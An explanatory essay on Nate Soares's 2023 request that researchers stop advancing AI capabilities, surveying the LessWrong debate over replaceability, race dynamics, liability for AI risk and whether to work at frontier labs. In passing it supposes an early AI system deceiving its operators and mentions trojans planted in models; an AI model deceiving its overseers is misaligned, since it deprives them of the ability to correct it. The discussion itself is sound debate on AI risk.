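# Nate Soares's 2023 request to stop advancing AI capabilities, and the norm of refusing such work

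## What Soares asked for in May 2023, and why

In May 2023 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted a four-paragraph message titled *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend. Capabilities work is research or engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, rather than to make them safe or understood. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time, and frontier labs are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Soares feared that pushing the frontier would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, before anyone knew how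 to align it.

The idea that people who think frontier AI is gravely dangerous should decline to advance it predates the post. When Soares published *A note about differential technological development* in 2022, one reader replied that without such a norm, people worried about AI risk "can't really collaborate on anything". This expectation can be called a "refusal norm", though the term is not Soares's.

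OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, in March 2023, two months before Soares's post. Two weeks after the release, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported on an open letter calling for a six-month ban on creating more powerful AI. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called for a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought this far too little. His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), argued that six months would not be enough to get people to take the problem as seriously as they needed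 to.

Soares explained in an opening note that the draft predated the letter and the article, and that travel had delayed it, so the request was not a reply to either. He asked individuals to stop regardless of what anyone else did, whereas the letter's signatories wanted labs to stop together, with governments forcing them to if necessary.

### The reasoning of December 2022

Soares put almost no argument into the post. Most of it is in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (Bensinger, 2022), an essay from five months earlier. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote the essay from Soares's notes and paraphrased his views, so the wording is mostly Bensinger's. In Soares's view, the whole world would ideally pause work that might bring AGI closer until researchers understood alignment better. Nobody could order such a pause, so the choice was left to each researcher and each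 company.

Soares doubted that the capabilities work of the time was likely to lead to a solution to alignment. Where it did help, it seemed to help with research that many people can do in parallel, while the bottleneck was research that has to be done in sequence. Soares also did not accept that the field needed stronger models before it could look for a better path, because researchers already had plenty of systems to study and their understanding lagged far behind what those systems could do.

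Bensinger acknowledged that more capable systems would teach researchers some new things about alignment, and that some trial and error with working AGI will be unavoidable. An AGI available tomorrow would make many useful experiments possible. But he argued that the technology would spread, and somebody would destroy the world by accident before anyone understood it well. Some errors are fatal, so researchers have to know in advance which ones to avoid. Soares also expected at most a few years between the arrival of AGI and the point where it was too late to act, which is enough time to adjust a detailed plan but not to invent a field. Capabilities progress could therefore be useful in several ways and still do harm on net.

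The most important claim for the refusal norm came from Bensinger, who wrote that a person can unilaterally lengthen "timelines" (estimates of how long it will be until AGI is built) simply by choosing not to shorten them. Bensinger added that small acts of this sort add up without coordination. This holds only to the extent that nobody else does the same work just as soon. Soares had partly conceded this in the 2022 note, where he wrote that mainstream advances matter less because somebody else is likely to have the same idea some months or years later.

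Soares applied the same standard to whole companies, and thought that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Google Brain and FAIR (Facebook's AI laboratory) should all pause capabilities work. Any one of them, Soares thought, would do good by pausing alone. Soares credited OpenAI for its charter, its willingness to argue with critics and the publication of its plans, but didn't think these came close to outweighing the harm of adding another organisation to the race. Soares suggested that people unwilling to stop could at least keep their capabilities results unpublished, including bare announcements that something is possible. Unpublished work still shortens timelines because information leaks, but perhaps by a good deal less.

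### Serial and parallel research

Much of this rests on a principle called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that enhance safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers at AI companies sometimes use the principle to defend their work, granting that it advances capabilities but arguing that it advances alignment more. Soares wrote the 2022 note to rebut that defence, using a small numerical model.

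Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split among 180 researchers working in parallel for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each need 25 years of continuous work, which hiring more people cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, the slow pieces are finished with a year to spare. But if a research programme completes all 900 parallel person-years and brings AGI two years closer, only 24 years remain, so the slow pieces are unfinished when AGI arrives and the outcome is fatal.

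The conclusion depends on how long before AGI the serial work would finish. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would make no difference in this model, because the serial work would still finish 13 years early. If AGI were 20 years away, the work would finish too late in any case. Losing two years changes the outcome only if the work would otherwise have finished less than two years before AGI, so the expected harm of shortening timelines is the probability of that case. Soares did not estimate this probability, and he said the real picture was more complicated than the toy model. A commenter on the note asked for numbers, arguing that nearly every action affects timelines somewhat and that its other effects often matter far more.

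What counts as serial is also open to dispute. Soares's clearest cases were theoretical: finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation, on the pattern of Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Such work may need a researcher to withdraw for years, or even a new generation raised on a half-right framework. Observing how existing models behave is closer to the parallel end. Several readers pushed back on this division:

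- One argued that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, has serial parts of its own, such as working out how to interpret a given type of model in the first place. More capable models might then be necessary for serial progress too.
- Another wondered whether building AGI has a serial bottleneck as well. If it does, research on the parallel parts of AI would hardly bring AGI closer, and much capabilities work would be less harmful than Soares supposed.
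- A third pointed out that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, when many people work at once. The answer was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle.

The toy model doesn't seem to me to offer an easy answer to the second objection, because it describes alignment and treats the date of AGI as given.

The model cannot show whether a given piece of capabilities research changes the date of AGI, because it takes that date as an input. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a later discussion thread, accepts Soares's distinction and collects ideas for working around it.

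The distinction came up again in the comments on the May 2023 post. A commenter suggested that doing capabilities research now is safer than doing it later, when more computing power could produce a sudden spurt of progress and leave no time for alignment. Another reader answered that the commenter was assuming the most important safety work happens in the last stretch before AGI. This reader guessed from the 2022 note that Soares would reject that assumption, and Soares replied "confirmed".

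### The text of the request

Soares called pushing the frontier "in the current paradigm" highly anti-social, and said that it contributes significantly, in expectation, to "the destruction of everything I know and love". "In expectation" means on a probability-weighted average, so the claim can apply to a project that ends up doing no harm. The current paradigm is deep learning, the training of very large neural networks. The phrase "in the current paradigm" matters because in 2022 Soares had looked more kindly on abstract theoretical work about agents and optimisation, even where it might yield capabilities advances.

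Soares addressed his request to people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He exempted those for whom an advance is a "mournful negative externality" of alignment research, meaning a side effect they regret. He suggested finding out why modern AI systems work as well as they do as a similarly fun alternative. Ideally, people would do this in a network spanning several organisations, and its members would promise not to use their insights to push the frontier before they understand what they are doing.

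In the post's last paragraph, Soares makes the request temporary. He considered it imperative to build AGI eventually because, as Bensinger had explained, MIRI's leadership believed that never building it would forfeit nearly all of the future's value. But Soares also believed that building it without understanding it would kill every human at once, a belief he states in the post without defending. He does not tell anyone to resign, and a researcher at a frontier lab could comply by moving to a different project there.

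### Hard cases

A job-seeker who wanted to work in AI safety, and was struggling to find a post outside the United States, asked which jobs the request covered. Research on GPT-5 at OpenAI clearly counted, but the job-seeker also asked about front-end work at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a strong but not leading company such as Cohere, and non-AI engineering at Google, as well as jobs at a hedge fund that invests in AI or a company that builds on OpenAI's models and so adds to its profits.

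The advice in the thread was to work on applications of existing AI, stay away from frontier work, and avoid front-end and infrastructure jobs at companies that advance capabilities. The advice against those jobs goes beyond Soares's text, since someone who designs a chat window does not directly advance capabilities. Nobody gave a specific verdict on the hedge fund or Google.

A link in the thread led to *AI capabilities vs AI products* (2023), which distinguishes companies that advance the state of the art from companies that only use it, such as the maker of a calorie-counting app. Even the app's maker contributes indirectly to capabilities, because it pays an AI vendor that can spend the money on stronger models, and the app's competitors may demand stronger models to keep up. But if many vendors end up selling interchangeable models, they will make little profit from that money. The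 size of the indirect contribution is hard to estimate, but this doesn't affect Soares's request, which covers only direct work.

The job-seeker's difficulty prompted another complaint that alignment had too few paid positions. One commenter wanted alignment organisations to hire people simply to keep them out of capabilities work. Another feared that this would tempt people to move towards capabilities work to get hired away from it.

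Another reader tested the exemption with a hypothetical plan. If the plan fails, it shortens timelines by some amount. If it works, it brings the world 10% of the way to aligned AGI, and there is a 20% chance that it gains time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. The reader asked whether to decide such cases by estimating the expected benefits and harms, while watching for wishful thinking. The reader gave the real example of ARC Evals, a group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. Its published findings may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals in repeated steps, though the reader guessed that this made a difference of at most a few weeks.

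Soares did not do the calculation, but replied that the request was about pushing the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose", not about every action with some chance of advancing it. Some alignment researchers were making trade-offs that Soares would not make, but the request was not for them. The request therefore exempts people who do capabilities work at the big labs and justify it by its help to alignment, but this does not mean that Soares approves of their work. In the 2022 note, Soares had judged that a large share of them were causing more harm than good.

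A commenter called M. Y. Zuo objected that any reader could claim to be the regretful exception, and asked why Soares had posted the request at all. One reply was that many people consider faster AI progress a benefit and so have no regret to cite as an excuse. At least one commenter in the thread held that view, writing that *not* advancing AI was anti-social because it prolonged human misery. Another reader granted that the qualifications gave people an excuse but expected the request to have some effect anyway. Soares had also acknowledged the risk of rationalisation, but still thought it worth asking people who openly push the frontier to stop.

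The reply shows that the request has an audience, but it is weaker evidence that the audience would listen. People who think faster progress is good reject the premise, and Soares does not argue for it in the post. The readers most likely to change what they do are probably those who already take the danger seriously and work on capabilities without having thought much about it. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate how many such people there were in 2023.

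### Can the two kinds of work be separated?

Both the exemption and the suggestion to study how models function depend on being able to tell alignment work from capabilities work. One commenter denied that the two can be separated in deep learning. Good interpretability tools are debugging tools, and engineers can improve a system faster when they can see what it is doing.

An opponent asked for a single major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and said there were almost none on record. This commenter proposed settling such questions by measuring a model's general performance and its safety before and after an intervention. The safety measure could be success at detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. If safety improved and general performance did not, the work would count as safety work. The commenter said the alternative was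 to trust researchers' intuitions about the value of their own work, which had encouraged risk-taking.

The example offered in response was Hyena Hierarchy, a model design intended to handle much longer texts. Its developers cited interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. This is weaker support than it seems, because a citation is evidence of inspiration but not of the decisive influence the opponent had asked about. Hyena also later failed at associative recall, which means retrieving an item from earlier in a text by its label, a task that standard transformer models can do.

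Still, the example shows that the proposed test is incomplete. Measuring a model before and after an intervention shows how the intervention changed that model, but not what engineers elsewhere will build after reading the paper. Soares suggested a network whose members promise to hold back their insights, which would address this spread of ideas. But the promise binds only the members, and anything they do publish is available to everyone else.

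## The objections of 2023: replacement, who remains in the labs, and rival developers

A lab can usually fill a job that somebody turns down. If the new hire does nearly the same work, turning the job down changes little. This argument, known as "replaceability", challenges the claim that one person can lengthen timelines simply by not shortening them.

### Replaceability

The clearest statement of the argument from 2023 is a comment on a blunter post from the same month as Soares's request. On 5 May, Nik Samoylov (2023), in *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit*, told staff at Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Meta and other companies that they were free to resign that day. One commenter put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% but still disagreed, arguing that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care far less about the danger. The commenter concluded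 that humanity was probably better off if the worried researcher stayed and could join in if many lab workers one day pressed their bosses for a pause or more alignment work.

Only part of this counts against Soares. If a researcher moves from capabilities to alignment within the same lab, the lab can fill the vacancy, so the point about replacement applies. But the researcher would still be at the lab on the day the commenter had in mind, and Soares's wording allows the move.

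Samoylov answered that a pause should happen now, and suggested in the comments that lab staff strike until their employers switched from capabilities research to alignment. The commenter thought a strike then would just get people fired, though it might achieve something in a year or two. Samoylov expected press coverage to protect the strikers, and also recommended forming a union. Another reader liked the idea but worried that a union would put salaries ahead of existential risk.

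A strike is a partial answer to replaceability, since a lab can replace one person more easily than hundreds at once, but many people have to join. In a separate thread, *Stop pushing the bus*, a commenter thought that only a general strike of all AI researchers would cause real delay, and that this was unrealistic. A smaller strike might still draw attention, and another reader expected it to carry weight in policy debates. By 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in London had held a union drive and begun to consider "research strikes", according to a comment on *What if AI safety employees unionised*, but the drive was over military contracts.

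Samoylov's post has a score of −29 on LessWrong. Samoylov had told readers that they were smart enough to see through the "wishful thinking, and self-deceit" of their employers' promises. One commenter explained the low score by saying that such appeals assume, often wrongly, that the right answer is obvious and that the listener is lying to themselves. A Christian who tells an atheist "you already know Jesus is God" makes the same mistake, as does an atheist who tells a Christian the reverse. Soares sharply criticizes the work in his request but makes no claim about what his readers secretly believe.

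### How much one departure changes

A hypothetical example shows how much the delay from researchers quitting depends on their replacements. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally good researchers on a five-year project, and its pace is proportional to the square root of their number, because people in a larger team duplicate more of each other's work. A replacement who is 95% as good counts as 0.95 of a researcher. If the lab then has the equivalent of N original researchers, the project takes 5 × √(1,000/N) years. The table shows the delay if people leave on the first day.

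| Departures | Nobody replaces them | Replacements are 95% as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 22 hours | about 1 hour |
| 100 | about 99 days | about 5 days |

When a lab replaces someone who leaves, it loses the equivalent of a twentieth of a researcher instead of a whole one, so the delay shrinks by a factor of about 20. Some delay remains in this example, but a hundred refusals add up to less than a week.

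The example assumes that the lab can always find someone nearly as good, which is doubtful for the most talented researchers. If the hundred replacements were only 75% as good, the delay would be about 23 days. A widespread refusal norm would tend to make replacements worse, because fewer people would be willing to take the jobs.

The effect of a refusal also depends on where the replacement comes from. If the lab hires from another frontier lab, the vacancy and the delay move to that lab. If it hires from alignment research, that field loses a researcher. The example also leaves out how a departure affects the people who hear of it. A resignation that persuades three colleagues to leave, or a minister to take the risk seriously, could easily matter more than 22 hours.

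Rival labs limit how much slowing the leader can delay AGI. If the nearest rival is 30 days behind, slowing the leader by 99 days delays AGI by only 30 days, and the rival builds it first.

### Adverse selection

The reply to Samoylov also held that the replacement would care less about the danger. Sebastian Marshall, who posts as lionhearted, wrote about this concern in *Devil's Advocate: Adverse Selection Against Conscientiousness*, posted on 28 May 2023 partly in reply to Soares. He considered what happens when thoughtful, conscientious people heed advice to stay out of a dangerous field. Progress slows if few people have the background to contribute, and it may stop if the field falls below the critical mass of contributors it needs. But if the field already has that critical mass, it carries on with fewer conscientious people in it.

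Marshall thought machine learning had already reached critical mass, and therefore encouraged thoughtful people to join the strongest teams, at companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, where they could be a voice of reason and shape what those teams built.

The outcomes can overlap, since a field may be well past critical mass and still short of its best people. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 researchers in the example above are especially careful, and 100 of these leave. If the lab replaces them with people who are not, the careful share falls from 20% to 10%. If it replaces nobody, the share falls to about 11%. The drop is nearly the same, but the departures delay progress by 99 days without replacement and by only 5 days with it. So adverse selection is a much stronger objection where replacement is easy.

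A commenter on Marshall's post thought that whether careful people should work at a lab depended on its odds of success. If OpenAI is doomed whatever it does, adding careful people makes no difference, and they should spend their time elsewhere. Marshall's reasoning is more persuasive if OpenAI has a good chance of working things out, because marginal improvements could then matter a great deal. The commenter thought Soares believed OpenAI was doomed, and guessed that he also had moral reasons that didn't depend on consequences.

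A second commenter rejected the argument altogether, writing that being thoughtful doesn't make anyone better at producing aligned AI. In this commenter's view, it can make people unwilling to build AI, but these companies exist to build it, and nobody can refuse and keep the job. On this view, discouraging careful people from joining does not increase the danger.

This goes too far. Staff at a lab make many decisions short of whether to build, such as how long to test a model and which results to publish, and careful people may make them differently. It is harder to say whether those decisions matter enough. Katja Grace doubted that they do in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published five months before the request. She argued that if superhuman systems will not have acceptable values, the feelings of the people who switch them on matter little, so long as they still switch them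 on. Grace suspected that people commonly overrate "having a person with my values doing X", but admitted that the world was messier than her argument assumed and that she would still very much want to be in the room.

The dispute is more awkward when the job is in safety. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, or if those companies filled their safety jobs with less capable or less worried people. The reply began with the point that the answer depended on what "work on safety" meant. Soares's request doesn't raise this difficulty, because it exempts alignment research.

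### The case against "individual withdrawal"

On 20 October 2023, the LessWrong user 307th published the longest case against refusing capabilities work, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. The essay distinguishes "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI stay out of the field or keep their research to themselves, from agreements between labs and from government enforcement, which applies to everyone. It quotes Soares's request as an example of individual withdrawal.

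307th also counted alignment researchers who avoid or withhold useful work, and software developers who decline to build apps on existing models. The request covers neither, but Soares had separately encouraged interpretability researchers to keep private any results that could significantly advance capabilities, so the charge of withholding fairly applies to Soares's wider views.

The essay lists several costs of leaving capabilities work:

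- Less cautious people would build the first AGI. 307th thought that, as things stood, the builders would probably take the risk very seriously and use "utmost caution".
- There would be fewer alignment jobs, because labs that worry about AI hire alignment researchers and other funding was already short. The remaining research would suffer from having less computing power and less access to the best models, and the people building those models would be less likely to read it.
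- Governments would be less likely to impose a pause. They listen to leading AI researchers, and if everyone who worries leaves, the experts who remain will say that there is no problem.

307th weighed these costs against a slowdown of unknown size, and left readers to estimate it. The essay argued that withdrawal could never stop capabilities work completely while many researchers saw no danger.

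Much of the argument depends on how hard alignment is. In the comments, 307th expected it not to be very hard and thought that teams taking proper precautions would probably be fine. Anyone who believes this has good reason to want careful people at the frontier of AI development. That reason is much weaker if, as Soares thinks, nobody yet knows what proper precautions would be.

The last item on the list drew the sharpest disagreement. One commenter thought that the causation ran at least partly the other way, because experts whose pay depends on a company developing AGI are less trustworthy as witnesses to its dangers. The commenter argued that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both prominent academic AI researchers, had gained credibility by not working at top labs. 307th replied that both researchers had earned their standing by publishing capabilities research, which the norm also discourages,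 so future professors of AI would be people who didn't care about the risk. The commenter accepted this as a possible concern but thought that it would take decades to have a large effect, longer than the time left before AGI. 307th thought a large effect could come in under ten years, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and had raised the profile of AI risk by 2022.

Another reader pointed out that expert opinion is not fixed. If many bright people decide against capabilities work, their decision is evidence about what experts think. They can also build credibility in policy or other fields. Some of the researchers who remained would still worry about the risks. In a 2022 survey that commenters on the essay discussed, the median machine-learning researcher who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and the mean was 14%. Only 162 people answered that question, so the figures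 are uncertain, but they suggest that concern extended well beyond the people most likely to heed Soares.

In the top reply, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that all the downsides the essay described were real to some degree. He added that companies with fewer worried staff would presumably also make less progress, a benefit the essay had played down. But he objected to any blanket rule. He thought somebody who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should keep asking what they are actually working on, whether they are doing the arguing they came to do, and whether their colleagues are changing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse. In his view, an investor in AI companies should ask what would happen without their money and whether they have any influence.

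307th answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. 307th thought fear makes people doubt uncertain benefits and believe in uncertain harms. Byrnes found this confused, because having less time for safety research raises the risk. Some actions greatly improve safety while barely shortening timelines, others shorten timelines a lot for little gain in safety, and a person who refuses to consider timelines can't tell them apart.

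Judging case by case is more accurate if people judge honestly, but it leaves even more room for excuses than the exemption in Soares's request. Byrnes's questions are also hardest to answer for people whose job has already changed their views.

### China and the logic of a race

One commenter asked Soares why the *Request* would have "even a shred of efficacy, given that China exists". This is the rival lab problem on a larger scale. If Chinese developers continue, an American researcher's refusal can delay AGI by no more than the American lead. But Grace argued that even a delay of a year or two would be valuable, since safety research continues in the meantime, and politics and public opinion can change quickly.

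People who raise this objection often add that the United States must race because China will. Grace tested this claim with a simple two-player game. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. An ordinary arms race has only these effects. In a "suicide race", any building also destroys everything, so both players lose their ten units. Grace also considered a version where the chance of destruction is 50%. The table gives the average payoffs. Where only one player builds, the builder's payoff is listed first.

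| | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | +9, −10 | −1, −10 | −11, −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −6 each | −11 each |

With these payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does when the chance of destruction is below 45%. Above 90%, building is always worse, so a rival's plans are no reason to join in. Between those thresholds, the best choice is to build if the other player builds and hold back if they hold back.

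Grace stressed that the numbers were made up and that extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss would lower the 45% threshold. The game therefore can't settle what any country should do, but it shows that "China will build it anyway" is not enough to justify racing. Whether racing is justified also depends on how dangerous AGI is, and Soares and the commenter probably disagreed about that.

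In a more detailed model of Grace's, each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one case, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. The best strategy is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because this gets the rival halfway to full safety. The result depends on the rival using the research, which it might not do.

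Grace also doubted that countries differ as much as the objection supposes. Even without an explicit agreement, many have held back from cloning humans or editing human genes, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But cloning offers a government far less military and economic power than AGI would, so this precedent offers only modest support.

### The cost of waiting

Soares's position contains a reply to the commenter who complained that holding AI back prolongs human misery. He asks only for a delay, and an AGI that kills everyone would not relieve any misery. But Grace acknowledged that while a delay would do little harm to later generations, people alive now might die just before the arrival of a technology that could have saved them.

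The disagreement is largely about how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. Around 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. Suppose that a safe AGI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is generous to the objection. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction is likely, and that another year of alignment research would help much, will easily accept that a delay could do this, but someone who puts the whole risk at 1% will not, because the extra year would have to remove about three quarters of it.

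Grace suggested that the choice might be less stark, because existing AI techniques could do a lot for medicine and longevity without any move towards AGI. She noted that others disagreed.

### Whether earlier progress is safer

In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, Byrnes had already answered in detail the remaining objection, that capabilities research is safer now than later. Byrnes uses "endgame" to mean the period just before or after people have AGI-like systems in front of them. The argument for hurrying is that the most important safety work happens in the endgame, and that the endgame will go better if it comes sooner. Soares confirmed in a one-word reply that he also rejected the first of these claims.

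Byrnes agreed that some safety work has to wait for the endgame, such as checking an AGI's source code, which can't be done until the AGI exists. But researchers in the endgame will be short of time for serial work, because somebody less careful will probably deploy AGI if they wait. New ideas also take years to be generally accepted, as evolution and plate tectonics did. And a researcher who watches an early system deceive its operators may not know how to fix it, or may have to start again with a different design.

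Byrnes was also unconvinced that an earlier endgame would go better. The fear that spare computing power will cause a sudden spurt of progress depends on a guess about what will hold AGI back. Byrnes expected it to be a lack of ideas, and thought there was already more than enough computing power for rapid progress once somebody had them.

A commenter on the essay offered a different reason for hurrying. If AI systems do most research before AGI arrives, the share of that work that goes to alignment is what matters. If three companies have the strongest models and one of them, Anthropic, concentrates on safety, about a third of the automated research might go to alignment. Two years later, with five more companies that care little about safety, the share might fall to an eighth.

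This argument doesn't need the first step of the usual version, which Byrnes and Soares rejected, because it is about who controls the research, not what people can learn from stronger models. It does need automated researchers that are safe to use and can do the theoretical work Soares thought most important. The commenter was unsure of this, and feared that labs would automate the parts of alignment that are easy to automate and leave the central problems unsolved.

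## From a request to career advice, late 2023 to 2025

Soares wrote the *Request* for people who were already advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, and he exempted alignment research. Over the next two years, other people extended the argument to the earlier decision of whether somebody who worries about AI should take any job at a frontier lab, even one in safety. Soares's later writing dealt with what AI companies owe the public and how candidly people talk about the danger.

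### What the companies owe

On 28 November 2023 Soares published *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, which links back to the request. He wanted to show that even people who distrust government have reason to object to what AI companies do.

Soares began with a factory whose lead dust threatens a neighbour's child. A libertarian may not want the state to close the factory, but can consistently demand that the owner pay for the damage. Sometimes the damage is more than the owner could pay, which is why liability insurance exists. Soares imagined a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing damage ten times greater than they can afford. If each of them puts a tenth of their wealth into a pool, the pool covers the one accident they should expect. Soares regarded taking such a risk without cover as a form of theft, because the person taking it keeps any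 gains but leaves other people with the losses.

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares concluded that an AI company would have to pay everyone whose life it puts at risk in advance. These payments would make reckless development unaffordable.

One commenter estimated a premium of about $100 billion a year by taking a forecast that gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100, valuing the world at 20 years of global output, and spreading the cost over 77 years. But by the same method, anyone with a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, which the commenter thought was almost cheating. There was also a loophole in which a company that planned to keep 10% of the future's wealth could offer to keep only 9%, call the difference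 its premium, and carry on as before. Another reader pointed out that many libertarians want to punish harm that has happened, and would not trust officials to put a price on predicted harm.

Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and defended only the principle. He did not expect anyone to adopt it. He favoured a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, and described this as a last resort after years of unsuccessful technical research.

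The principle is relevant to individual refusal because it doesn't depend on how much difference one person makes. If a company wrongs people by risking their lives without paying them, the fact that a rival would do the same is a weak excuse. But Soares applied the principle only to companies, and did not say how much of the debt their engineers owe.

### Blame for the job or for the act

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urged people to say plainly what they believe about AI. He used "courage" to mean naming the real concern, which people can do politely. Someone would lack this courage if they feared superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but talked to politicians only about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons.

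His main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five gave strong praise. This suggests that people in such circles may be willing to listen to blunt arguments, though endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law.

In one example that applies directly to lab staff, he imagined someone who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but who is building it anyway because they believe they will do it better than the next person. Soares called the statement courageous and the action "perhaps a bit cowardly". The book's online supplement gives similar advice about candour, which applies whether or not the speaker works at a lab. In *Isn't it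 smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares warned that people who offer sanitised arguments will seem confused or less than honest.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted to go much further. Commenting on the courage post, he argued that nobody will believe a warning of extinction from people who refuse to condemn those causing the danger. He wanted critics to call lab employees evil, including those in safety jobs, and to ostracise them until they quit and spoke out against their former employers.

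Another commenter, TsviBT, answered that a person can do evil without being evil, and that the label "evil" makes it harder for someone to change their mind gradually. A commenter called Ben thought that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and were morally responsible for it. But he would not call them evil, because he was unsure about their characters and thought many would behave well in other circumstances.

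Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, was one of the people Miller wanted to shame. He doubted that shaming would work on him, and he objected strongly to a comparison with Nazi officials that had come up in the thread. He said he worked on alignment because he took the risk seriously. Someone replied that people who believe the danger is real can hardly avoid concluding that lab staff are doing enormous harm, whatever their intentions.

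An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities made the clearest case for judging particular acts. The employee thought critics should condemn companies that break commitments, people who take roles that violate their own stated principles, and people who misstate their beliefs to win favour. Merely taking a job was usually different, the employee argued, because the person taking it doesn't expect it to do the harm the critic expects. Ben thought ignorance was not enough of an excuse, because someone who works hard to elect a politician bears some responsibility if that politician's decisions kill thousands of people. The employee then accepted that negligence or wilful ignorance could be a serious moral failing.

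The employee believed that their work reduced existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25%. They were knowingly accepting a risk to everyone on everyone's behalf, which is what Soares had objected to in 2023.

As moderator of the thread, Soares ruled that it was squarely on topic to ask whether people who believe capabilities work is evil lack courage if they avoid saying so out of social discomfort. He thought that asking whether AI company employees are evil was sliding into mere controversy, and he did not give a verdict on them himself.

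### The case against taking any job at a lab

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls for career advisers to stop recommending positions at the labs, in the hope that this would alert a whole community to how little the labs cared about safety. Joe Rogero's essay *So you want to work at a frontier AI lab* (2025) goes through the reasons for taking such a job one by one. Rogero always says no when software engineers ask whether they should work at a frontier lab, and advises people who already work at one to move elsewhere.

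Rogero departs furthest from Soares's request on safety research. Rogero thinks most safety work at the labs helps them keep scaling up their models, or gives them an excuse to, without solving the hard problems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It is widely considered an alignment technique, but it was also a breakthrough for selling chatbots. Rogero credits the labs with some landmark research but doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much. A researcher who did find something important might also be under a contract that forbids taking it elsewhere.

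As for learning skills, Rogero argues that anyone a frontier lab would hire for machine learning research could probably do high-quality research elsewhere. The labs also have high turnover and offer little mentoring. This is a good argument for people who want to learn machine learning, but weaker for those who want to learn how a frontier lab makes decisions.

Rogero is even more doubtful about steering a company from within. A newcomer would have to win an influential position without absorbing the company's outlook, then push against its commercial incentives and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Rogero thinks that safety-minded people at OpenAI already tried this and failed to overcome the incentives. A commenter on a similar post added that people tend to overestimate their influence on their colleagues and underestimate their colleagues' influence on them.

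The last reason is that somebody inside could sound the alarm. Rogero is sympathetic to this but has three doubts:

- Seniority gates access. Labs will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out.
- A whistleblower usually gets only one chance. Even if the law prevents a dismissal, the company can move the person away from sensitive research. Someone who saves that chance for the right moment may wait too long.
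- A warning needs evidence that outsiders find clear. There may never be a single obvious turning point, and what looks reckless to a researcher may mean little to a politician.

The second doubt applies more to secrets than to opinions, because an employee can state a belief about the danger many times but can reveal a hidden test result only once. Fortune (2026) reported that when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly confirmed some of the claims.

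### Whether the labs can solve alignment

A commenter asked Rogero how anyone would align AI if the leading labs had no alignment researchers, since good research done elsewhere is wasted if nobody at the labs puts it into practice. Rogero replied that capabilities staff could probably follow a reliable manual if outsiders wrote one. Without one, Rogero argued, a company that built superintelligence as fast as its rivals would kill everyone, however hard it tried to be safe.

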